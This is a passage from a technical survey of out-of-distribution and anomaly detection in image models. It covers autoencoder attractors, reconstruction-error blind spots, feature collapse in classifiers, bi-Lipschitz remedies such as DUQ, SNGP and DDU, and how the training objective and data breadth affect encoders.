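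A second measurement also suggests that these autoencoders did not simply move random images to the nearest digit-like point. At larger latent sizes, the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder reversed orientation, as a mirror does, for about half the images in most of the random datasets, but rarely for digits. Agarwala and colleagues argue that shifting an input straight onto the digits' surface would never cause a reversal.

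Factor-based tests of encoders avoid the ambiguity by reading the latent vector without a decoder.

### Repeated passes that end at a training image

Repeatedly applying some autoencoders to an unfamiliar input leads back to an individual training example, which the autoencoder stores as an attractor. One pass through the encoder E and decoder D computes f(x) = D(E(x)). A fixed point is an input that f leaves unchanged. It is an attractor if repeated passes from every sufficiently close starting point converge to it, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that do so.

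Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested for attractors using the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the autoencoder f. A fixed point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues there are below 1 in absolute value, and it is not an attractor if any is above 1. For example, if every eigenvalue is 0.9, one pass reduces a small distance from the fixed point to 90% of its original size, and 100 passes reduce it to less than 0.01%. A projection onto a surface has eigenvalues of 1 along the surface. Every point on the surface is therefore a fixed point, and repeated passes do not move points along it toward the training examples.

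The researchers trained a ten-layer network on 500 small ImageNet photographs until its error fell below 10⁻⁸. All 500 photographs passed the eigenvalue test. The researchers then applied the network repeatedly, starting from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training photographs. Other networks in the study had additional attractors.

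This network maps an unfamiliar input onto its training data over repeated passes, not in a single pass. A network that had stored 2,000 MNIST digits could return a new digit almost unchanged after one pass, but repeated passes turned it into one of the training digits. The training example it reaches need not be the one closest to the input. In a two-dimensional experiment, the basins did not match the regions closest to each training point, although the photograph network recovered corrupted images about as often as a nearest-neighbour search did.

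An autoencoder stores its training examples as attractors only if it is large relative to its training set. Among networks with 512 units per layer trained on 100 digits, one with a single hidden layer stored none of the digits as attractors, one with 16 layers stored 49, and one with 31 layers stored 99.

An exact fit to the training data is not enough. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a network can reproduce a training example perfectly without making it an attractor, so the attractors depend on which of the many perfect fits training finds. For a network with one hidden layer, one training example and specially chosen starting weights, they calculated the largest eigenvalue after training:

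λ = v · φ′(v) / φ(v)

where φ is the activation function and v is the weight that training produces. In their example with two sigmoid units, v is about 0.929 and λ about 0.263, so the training example is an attractor.

### Following the path through latent space

Fumero and colleagues studied repeated passes in less extreme autoencoders by following the latent vector instead of the image. At each point z in latent space, they drew the arrow

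V(z) = E(D(z)) − z

which shows how far one round of decoding and encoding moves z, and in which direction. Together the arrows form a latent vector field. In the linear example every arrow has length zero, because decoding and re-encoding any number returns it unchanged.

The researchers give a theorem under which the arrows point towards regions where training data are denser. It assumes that the map brings all points closer together throughout a convex region containing every fixed point. Such a map can have only one fixed point, so the theorem does not cover networks with several attractors. For those networks, the evidence comes from experiments.

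One experiment used 30 autoencoders trained on CIFAR, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with latent sizes from 2 to 512. Each decoded attractor was compared with the most similar training image. At latent sizes from 2 to 16, the attractors closely resembled training images, and the autoencoders reconstructed new images poorly. At larger sizes, reconstruction improved and the attractors looked less like individual training images.

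Fumero and colleagues describe these two regimes as memorisation and generalisation. The memorisation at small sizes comes from a tight constraint on the network, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues used large networks and few examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted an image as recovered only if the error was below 10⁻⁷, but Fumero and colleagues used cosine similarity. A blurred, typical digit might also score highly on that measure.

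In an MNIST autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions, the field had a single attractor before training and gained more during training. Noise and real digits led to increasingly similar attractors, but their paths became easier to tell apart. An unfamiliar input can therefore end up among familiar ones and still be detectable from its path.

To use this for OOD detection, the researchers took ViT-MAE, a vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet by filling in hidden parts of photographs. They computed attractors from 2,000 ImageNet images. The score for a new image was the average distance from the points on its path to those attractors:

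score = (1/N) Σ d(zᵢ, training attractors)

The table compares its AUROC with that of a nearest-neighbour score, which averaged the distance to 2,000 neighbours.

| Unfamiliar images | Path score | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 91.2% | 42.6% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 91.0% | 32.4% |
| Textures | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 91.3% | 68.6% |

The path score was much more consistent, but the comparison probably exaggerates its advantage. ImageNet has fewer than 2,000 photographs per class, so the nearest-neighbour average must include images from other classes. A smaller neighbourhood, or vectors of unit length as in Sun and colleagues' method, might have improved the nearest-neighbour score. The path score's false positive rate was still between 26% and 30%.

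### When reconstruction error detects an anomaly

Many anomaly detectors train an autoencoder on normal data and flag any input with a high reconstruction error. This works if the decoder can produce normal data and little else, because an input's error is at least its distance from the nearest output the decoder can produce. In *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026), a favourable example, ten autoencoders reproduced the main features of most stars' spectra, and the researchers flagged the spectra that several models reconstructed badly. Requiring several models to agree reduces false alarms from a single poor model, but it still misses any anomaly that all ten reconstruct well.

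*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that ordinary training does not require an autoencoder to have high errors on unfamiliar inputs. The surface of inputs it reconstructs well can therefore extend far beyond the normal data.

Bouman and Heskes looked for images that an autoencoder reconstructs well even though they don't resemble its training data. Their autoencoder had a two-dimensional latent space and was trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points from a grid in that space and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed the resulting images. One image, which resembled none of the three digits, had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. An anomaly detector based on reconstruction error would have ranked that image as more normal than every training digit.

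The search began with images that the decoder had produced, all of which a perfect projection would reconstruct without error. The search therefore proves that blind spots exist, but not that real anomalies often fall into them. The blind spots varied with the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes disappeared in one round of training and returned in the next. A user who has only normal data cannot easily tell whether a particular network has them.

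Adding a distance in latent space to the reconstruction error can catch inputs that lie on the surface but far from the training data, such as (300, 0) in the linear example. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and treated the other nine as unfamiliar. They divided the reconstruction error and the Mahalanobis distance of the latent vector each by its standard deviation on familiar data, then added the two. The table gives the false positive rate.

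| Familiar digit | Latent size | Error alone | Error and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 100% | 26% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.8% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 27% | 66% |
| 2 | 798 | 100% | 99% |

The combined score usually helped, but not for the digit 5 when the autoencoder had two latent dimensions. With 798 latent dimensions, more than the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the autoencoder could in principle copy any input. In that setting, neither score was useful for the digit 2.

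*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) uses lines and planes to analyse another problem, which arises when normal data form several distinct groups. Suppose normal inputs lie on either the first or the second axis of a three-dimensional space. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both axes must reproduce the whole plane through them, because it reconstructs (3, 3, 0) as the sum of its reconstructions of (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). If the network has too little capacity, it may keep only what the groups share, which here is the origin. The table gives the errors for a perfect projection onto each of these sets.

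| Input | Whole plane | The two axes | Origin only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Anomaly (3, 3, 0) | 0 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Anomaly (3, 0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A surface that is too large misses the anomaly at (3, 3, 0), and one that is too small gives normal inputs high errors. Yamaç and colleagues call these failures join blindness and meet preference. In their experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data, 8s had high reconstruction errors but 1s had low ones. A second autoencoder, trained on the first one's latent vectors, gave the 1s high errors and mostly reconstructed them as shapes like 7s.

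When anomalies are simpler than normal data, they can even have lower reconstruction error and so be ranked as more normal. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its reconstruction quality rose from 27.6 decibels for sharp images to 37.0 for the most strongly blurred ones, so the squared error was almost nine times smaller. Its average AUROC over seven blur tests was 13%. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed sharp and blurred images almost equally well, at 63.0 and 62.7 decibels, and its AUROC was 57%.

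The researchers' remedy is to train on altered copies of normal images. One term in the loss pulls the reconstruction of a copy towards the original image, and another pushes it away from the altered copy:

loss = d(r, s) + max(0, α · d(c, s) − d(r, c))

Here s is the original, c is the altered copy, r is the reconstruction of c, d is a distance, and α sets how strongly to push. Adding this loss to the usual reconstruction loss raised the average AUROC on blurred images to 89%. The average over 16 tests that also included noise, rain and underwater scenes was 93%, compared with 50% for the ordinary autoencoder. The altered training copies included artificial blur and noise, but not rain or underwater effects.

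The theoretical guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration used in training, and detecting new classes of object remains difficult. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal data and the other nine as anomalies, the full method, which adds a second autoencoder, had an average AUROC of 71.7%, compared with 69.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The researchers also used some anomalies to choose which version of each network to keep, which would not be possible if the anomalies were unknown.

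Bringing an autoencoder closer to a true projection can make reconstruction error more informative but distance in latent space less informative, which is a problem for detectors that use only latent vectors. Yamaç and colleagues predicted that this change would move anomalies towards normal data in latent space. They tested the prediction on MNIST in 16 configurations with the new loss, and the anomalies moved closer in every configuration by all four measures.

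## Training experiments: what makes an encoder keep or lose differences

An autoencoder must keep enough of each training image to rebuild it, but a classifier can discard any difference that does not affect the labels. The classifier's encodings of unfamiliar inputs can then overlap with those of training inputs, which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) called feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

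They illustrate it with a task whose inputs are pairs of numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a few random errors, so the best classifier ignores x₂. In the input (1, 1000), x₂ is 1,000 standard deviations from its mean, but an encoder that keeps only x₁ cannot distinguish this input from (1, 0).

Whether the classifier is wrong to ignore an extreme value of x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. If it is a medical reading, a doctor would want to know about the extreme value, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine whether ignoring the value is a mistake.

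*Beyond the Class Subspace* uses a linear encoder, z = Ax, to explain why training may remove all trace of x₂ when it doesn't help the classifier. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Any part of A that responds to an input direction with no information about the label increases this penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution sets it to zero. This result describes the optimum for a linear model. A deep network may stop well short of it, which would allow for the leftover differences that Zöngür and colleagues found in ImageNet classifiers.

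### The bi-Lipschitz condition

Several methods try to prevent collapse by tying distances between representations to distances between inputs. They aim for an encoder h that meets the bi-Lipschitz condition

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Here d is a chosen distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants.

The lower bound prevents collapse. If L₁ is 0.5, two images that are 10 units apart must have representations at least 5 units apart. The upper bound limits how much the encoder can magnify small differences. If L₂ is 2, the same two representations can be at most 20 units apart, so a little noise in an image cannot move its representation far. The upper bound alone is not enough, because an encoder that gives every image the same vector also satisfies it.

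An encoder that outputs fewer numbers than it receives cannot meet the lower bound for all possible inputs, because a continuous function into a space with fewer dimensions must send some different inputs to the same vector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and its ResNet-18 representation has 512, so at best the bound holds for a restricted set of images, such as natural photographs. Researchers encourage the bound during training and then test whether OOD detection improves.

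### Penalising flat and steep gradients

The method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax with a measure of closeness to a learned centre for each class:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where e_c is the centre of class c, W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of entries in e_c, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. K_c is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away from it. An input with a low value for every class counts as unfamiliar.

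This output layer cannot recover differences that the encoder has already lost. DUQ therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ lists how fast the sum of the closeness values changes with each input number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows as the gradient gets longer or shorter. In a two-dimensional test, a version that penalised only gradients longer than 1 left the network confident far from the data.

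With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%. An ordinary softmax classifier, which DUQ was meant to improve on, reached 90.6%, so DUQ outperformed it only with the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. On Fashion-MNIST with MNIST as the unfamiliar data, the best setting raised the AUROC only from 94.8% to 95.5%, and the strongest penalty lowered it to 93.4%.

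Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for the improvement speculative, because collapse remains mathematically possible. The penalty controls the length of a single gradient and has no effect on sensitivity in directions perpendicular to it. In the two-number task, an encoder could respond to x₁ at the rate the penalty targets, ignore x₂ and incur no penalty. The penalty also increased the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data from 27 to 103 seconds.

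*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) drops DUQ's gradient penalty and replaces its encoder with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction.

### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

A cheaper method relies on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A residual layer computes x + g(x), where g is the part with trainable weights. If g shrinks every distance to at most a fraction c of its original size, with c below 1, it can cancel at most that fraction of the difference between two inputs. The layer therefore satisfies

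(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

Spectral normalisation keeps c small by limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Without the residual connection, spectral normalisation would provide only an upper bound.

The bounds multiply from layer to layer. For ten residual layers with c = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the upper bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The formal guarantee for a deep network can therefore be very weak, even if the network preserves distances much better in practice.

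Liu, Padhy and colleagues use this combination in SNGP, which they first published in 2020 and describe in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). SNGP also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training representations. In a two-dimensional example, only the network with both changes had low confidence far from the training data. A network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer was still confident there. When a Gaussian process was added to an unconstrained encoder, the representations collapsed, so distant points looked like training data.

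Liu and colleagues also derive what a classifier should predict when the correct labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything. The prediction with the best worst-case score is

P(familiar) · (the classifier's prediction) + P(unfamiliar) · (equal probability for every class)

Suppose a dog-and-cat classifier gives an image a 97% probability of "dog", but the image has only a 30% chance of being familiar. The best prediction is then 0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 64% dog. This method always falls back on an even split, whereas the optimal constant solution follows the class shares in the training data. Liu and colleagues note that an even split is too cautious for a new class closely related to a known one, such as pickup trucks for a classifier trained on trucks.

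### Measuring density after training

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU) tests whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are needed. It keeps the residual connections and spectral normalisation, trains an ordinary softmax classifier, and then fits one Gaussian per class to the representations. The table gives its 2021 results for a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The last three columns each give the AUROC for one unfamiliar dataset. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

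| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 96.0% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five networks combined | 96.6% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DUQ did worse than the plain softmax on all three datasets, and SNGP did better on two. DDU was the best single network on all three and roughly matched the five combined networks. On the harder task of telling CIFAR-100 from Tiny-ImageNet, DDU scored 83.1%, softmax entropy 81.5% and SNGP 78.9%.

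These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the encoder, because DDU also uses a different score from the softmax baseline. Another experiment in the same paper tests for collapse more directly. Researchers trained three networks on MNIST digits, including some deliberately ambiguous ones, and measured the density of Fashion-MNIST images in each network's representation space. The densities of clothing and digits overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, but were clearly separate in a ResNet-18, which has residual connections and was trained with spectral normalisation. The experiment cannot show which of these two features mattered, because the ResNet had both.

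### Rebuilding the input as an extra task

Another way to discourage collapse is to give the encoder a task that requires more information than the labels do. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* groups such methods together as "informative representations". One of them attaches a decoder to the classifier and adds the reconstruction error to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ‖x − D(h(x))‖²

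A decoder can accurately rebuild two different training images only if their representations differ. Training an encoder with a decoder therefore encourages it to keep differences between images, but does not impose a fixed relation between the distance separating two images and the distance separating their representations. Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to tell individual images apart, has a similar purpose. Invertible networks go further because their layers are reversible and cannot lose information before the final classification step.

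*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) tested a reconstruction loss on two methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass: NatPN, which estimates density in the representation space, and DUE, which uses a Gaussian process. In the paper's artificial examples, features that did not help separate the classes could collapse completely despite this loss. The loss did not improve out-of-distribution detection. It helped networks trained on MNIST classify coloured digits, but this benefit did not extend to more complex datasets.

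A likely reason is that the loss applies only to training images. If a feature hardly varies among them, the decoder can supply a typical value for it, so the encoder does not need to record it. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training data in that feature.

### How well the remedies work

Benchmarks such as those in the DDU table test whether a score separates two datasets. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* instead examined calibration, meaning how well a model's uncertainty tracks its mistakes as images gradually change. It tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and a reconstruction-based method on corrupted photographs and on pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes, some of which came from a driving simulator.

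The methods worked on these larger tasks and detected OOD inputs well, but many of them were poorly calibrated under shift. For some techniques, strengthening the constraint on the encoder was only weakly related to detection and calibration. Detecting a change is a different goal from predicting errors, because an encoder that preserves a change in lighting will place the darker images far from the training data even if the classifier still labels them correctly.

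SNGP and DDU both combine residual connections with a limit on the weights, and Charpentier and colleagues tested the effect of each. Constrained networks showed less collapse, but most of the benefit came from the residual connections rather than the limit on the weights. The full bi-Lipschitz constraint improved detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

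The constraint also reduced accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. For example, constrained networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits did worse on coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the constraint forces the encoder to represent colour, which is irrelevant to the digit and can mislead the classifier. An encoder that discarded colour would map the coloured digits onto the familiar ones, which is correct for this task.

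In *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) argue that Lipschitz constraints can even cause collapse. They cite a theorem about a function f with upper Lipschitz constant τ, applied to Gaussian inputs with standard deviation σ:

P(|f(x) − average of f| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−s² / (2τ²σ²))

A smaller τ forces the outputs closer to their average, but this is not enough to show collapse, because halving every representation also halves τ and leaves the relative distances between familiar and unfamiliar inputs unchanged. The theorem also gives no result for the lower bound, which is the part of the condition that prevents collapse.

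Zhang and colleagues propose describing each representation by its cosine similarity to learned reference vectors, or prototypes. They report better detection than several earlier methods, and their approach works without residual connections. Their proof establishes only an upper bound. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a representation that extrapolated along a familiar direction would look the same as a familiar one.

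DUQ and DDU are still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes both. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (July 2026), a survey, describes such methods as attractive for systems that must respond quickly, but repeats the warning that their reliability depends on architecture and training choices.

### Pixel distance and meaningful distance

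The coloured digits suggest a more basic objection to the bi-Lipschitz condition. It preserves whatever distance one chooses for d, but *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance, which for images is the distance between pixel values.

That distance often doesn't match how much the content of an image changes. Suppose a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has values from 0 to 1. Brightening all 12,288 values by 0.1 moves the image by 0.1 × √12,288, or about 11.1 units. Replacing an object that covers 10 by 10 pixels, with each of its 300 values changing by 0.5, moves the image by 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7 units. The lower bound would therefore require the encoder to preserve a larger difference for the brightness change than for the object change.

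For the same reason, the lower bound does not guarantee detection. Two photographs of dogs may differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a dog and one of an airplane against a similar background. An encoder could preserve these distances and still place the airplane no further from the training data than an ordinary dog.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the distance d should reflect meaningful differences. For sentences, they say, it should measure similarity of meaning rather than the number of edits that turn one sentence into another. Their method cannot choose such a distance, so the designer must supply it through the form of the input or the architecture. Convolutional layers, for example, respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears, which builds in the assumption that position matters little. Training on varied data is another source of meaningful differences.

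### Training on a single kind of image

When a classifier is trained on only one kind of image, such as tissue slides, nothing in the training makes it keep the features that all those images share. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (March 2026) measured the effect on eight datasets: two kinds of microscope image, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. Its main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on one dataset at a time.

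The paper measures how many directions a representation uses by its effective rank:

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance in the i-th main direction. If the variance is spread equally over seven directions, r is 7. The representation had 2,048 numbers, but on six of the datasets its effective rank was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of training classes. For waste, the effective rank was about 13 times the number of classes, and for rocks 62 times. As the paper predicts, less was lost in these two datasets, whose images varied widely within each class.

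A theorem in the paper bounds how much this compression lets nearest-neighbour distance differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two groups' representations differ by at most ε within the class directions, and their average squared length outside those directions is at most τ², then their distance scores differ by at most about ε + 4τ² on average. One step of the proof gives a term proportional to τ instead of τ², which is larger when τ is small, so the guarantee seems weaker than the paper states. The conclusion is still plausible, because the two groups of vectors nearly coincide when ε and τ are both close to zero.

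The measurements suggest that the collapse was substantial but left some difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. On the six strongly compressed datasets, unfamiliar images had larger components outside the class directions in 28 of 30 tests. Mahalanobis distance, which is sensitive to these components, averaged an AUROC of 91.2% on images of other kinds, compared with 81.0% for softmax confidence.

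The proposed remedy uses a second encoder, the self-supervised DINOv2, as a teacher because it has learned from many kinds of image. Training works as follows:

1. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, represents each training image.
2. The training program removes the directions in which the teacher's average vectors for the classes differ. What remains describes style, texture and other variation within classes.
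3. The new network learns to classify the image. A small extra network also learns to predict the direction of the teacher's remainder from the new network's representation.

The loss is the sum of the usual classification loss and one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual remainders. After training, the designer discards the teacher and the extra network, so the finished classifier runs as fast as it would without them.

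The table gives average false alarm rates for detection with Mahalanobis distance. In this paper, the false alarm rate is the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. "Other kinds of image" includes digits, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays, and "withheld classes" means new classes from the same dataset.

| Encoder | Other kinds of image | Withheld classes |
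|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, further trained on one dataset | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Teacher-guided training nearly halved the false alarms for other kinds of image. It also increased the effective rank, for example from 4.5 to 47 on yoga poses and from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images. New classes from the same dataset remained very hard to detect.

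The last two rows show the same network before and after training on one dataset's labels. Training raised the false alarm rate for other kinds of image from 1.1% to 22.3%, which is strong evidence that it removed differences the encoder had kept. It also lowered the rate for withheld classes from 81.2% to 68.3%. Learning to distinguish known tissue types, for instance, seems to make an encoder more sensitive to differences between tissues and less sensitive to whether an image shows tissue at all.

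Supervised contrastive learning uses the same labels, but trains the encoder to bring images of the same class together and separate different classes. With it, the ResNet-50's false alarm rates were 32.0% and 80.8%, both higher than with ordinary training.

### Supervised and self-supervised encoders on the same data

DINOv2 learned without labels and saw far more varied images than an ordinary classifier does. Studying the effect of the objective alone requires comparing encoders that learned from the same data. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) compares encoders trained only on ImageNet. It leaves out DINOv2 because that model's training data covered the kinds of image in nearly all common test sets.

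Some encoders had learned to predict ImageNet labels. The others had learned without labels, each by one of four methods. MoCo-v3, DINO and VICReg train an encoder to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image, while the masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The researchers ran each encoder on 26 datasets, clustered the resulting vectors with standard algorithms, and compared the clusters with the true labels. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 100 when it is perfect.

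The table compares the self-supervised encoders, apart from MAE, with the supervised ones, in percentage points. The last column shows how their scores changed after further training on ImageNet labels.

| Test data | Difference from supervised | Change after training on labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and similar photographs | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| Known classes with a new appearance | −7.5 | +8.1 |
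| New classes in similar photographs | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Very different images | +4.1 | −5.8 |

The images very different from the training data included faces, tumour tissue, textures, satellite images and digits. Self-supervised encoders grouped these somewhat better than supervised encoders did, but training on ImageNet labels more than reversed this advantage. Labels help an encoder with images close to its training data but make it somewhat worse at distinguishing images far from it. DINOv2 showed a similar trade-off after training on a single dataset.

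Both kinds of encoder could separate some classes they had never seen. Clustering raw pixels or the outputs of untrained networks gave negligible scores, so the structure came from training. That structure was mostly coarse. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, the clusters matched broad groups such as kingdoms and taxonomic classes well, but for species they accounted for at most about 10% of the information in the labels. An encoder can also score low and still preserve differences between images. On house numbers, the clusters followed the colour and font of the digits more than their identity.

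Another experiment suggests why self-supervised encoders did worse on ordinary photographs. Lowe and colleagues placed objects on backgrounds from other photographs. A supervised ResNet-50 scored 71 with backgrounds from the same class and 60 with random backgrounds. The VICReg version scored 58 and 40. The researchers suggest that self-supervised training, which gives each image its own representation, mixes the object with its background. Supervised training seems better at prioritizing the object. The DINO vision transformer was an exception among the self-supervised encoders, scoring 73 and 61, perhaps because it had learned to attend to the object.

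The study's clustering result rules out the collapse of all new classes onto a single point, but it does not show whether unfamiliar images land among familiar ones. For example, an encoder trained on dogs and cats could map every airplane onto the dogs and every ship onto the cats. The airplanes and ships would then form two perfect clusters, even though both overlap completely with the training data.

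### Vector length in an encoder trained without labels

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, November 2026) measured that position more directly, using the length of the representation. The paper studied LeJEPA, a self-supervised method from 2025. LeJEPA creates several views of each image by cropping and recolouring it, and an alignment term in the loss pulls the vectors of these views together. That term alone would allow the encoder to give every image the same vector, so a second term pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution that spreads equally in all directions.

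Das and Chaudhari found that this second term is a weak safeguard. They created batches of 256 vectors with 64 entries, confined them to a 32-dimensional subspace, and adjusted them to minimise the term. The statistical test behind the term accepted 90% of these batches as equally spread in all 64 directions. Das and Chaudhari replaced the term with PolarReg, which separately controls the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them.

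With either term, the encoder gave shorter vectors to ambiguous images. If all views of image i have vectors of length ρᵢ, the alignment term is proportional to

Σ ρᵢ² Dᵢ

where Dᵢ measures how much the directions of the views differ. Suppose one image has a disagreement of 0.1 and another 0.4, and the available lengths are 15 and 17. Giving the longer vector to the clearer image costs 17² × 0.1 + 15² × 0.4 = 118.9. The reverse costs 138.1, so training favours short vectors for images whose views disagree.

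Das and Chaudhari expected images unlike the training data to have high disagreement too, and therefore short vectors. They tested this on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with PolarReg, flagging images whose vectors were unusually short. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar images from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Retina images | 95% |
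| Abdominal CT scans | 91% |
| Chest X-rays | 82% |
| Aerial scenes | 81% |
| Galaxies | 80% |
| ImageNet averaged over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels | 99% |
| ImageNet averaged over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels | 90% |
| ImageNet with strong blur | 76% |
| ImageNet with contrast reduced to a tenth | 76% |
| ImageNet with mild blur | 50% |
| ImageNet with half the contrast | 50% |

Images from other fields thus tended to have short vectors, as unfamiliar images often do in supervised networks. The test failed completely on mild blur and moderate changes in contrast. The training views had included similar changes, which taught the encoder to ignore them.

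The formula covers only images in the training set, so it does not predict the short vectors of X-rays and galaxies, which were found by experiment. The tests did not include new classes of everyday objects, which are the hardest case for most detectors. A short vector can also mean that a familiar image is ambiguous. A classifier was 91.8% accurate on the 10% of ImageNet images with the longest vectors, compared with 76.7% on all of them. Because the test flags only short vectors, it would miss an input that the encoder had extrapolated to an unusually long vector.

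### Where the breadth of data matters

Every encoder that Lowe and colleagues compared learned from ImageNet, so their comparison cannot show the effect of more varied data. Charpentier and colleagues varied the pretraining data. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on different sets of images, then trained it on CIFAR-100 together with an uncertainty method. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a score for detecting unfamiliar images, averaged over five datasets.

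| Pretraining data | DUE accuracy | DUE detection | NatPN accuracy | NatPN detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 79.9% |
| A tenth of CIFAR-100 | 63.9% | 72.4% | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 81.7% | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 90.2% | 84.2% | 85.0% |

Pretraining on the full CIFAR-100 set hardly changed detection, while pretraining on ImageNet improved it by about 5 points for NatPN and 10 for DUE. The network and later training were the same, so the difference between these two results must come from the pretraining data. ImageNet is both larger and more varied, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of variety.

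This result also makes it less likely that encoders need self-supervision to keep differences, as does the near-absence of overlap in Pearce and colleagues' pretrained network.

It is harder to tell whether the training objective or the breadth of the training data explains the unchanged DINOv2's near-perfect detection of other kinds of image. In the ImageNet comparison, learning without labels improved the clustering of very different images by only 4.1 points, which suggests that the objective alone would not be enough. But clustering scores and false alarm rates measure different things, and no experiment here trained an encoder with DINOv2's method on narrow data and tested it in the same way. Broad training data also changes which images are unfamiliar. A satellite image is new to an encoder that has seen only tissue slides, but DINOv2 may have learned from many similar images, in which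 case it can separate satellite images from tissue slides without handling anything new.

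## Language models and applied systems

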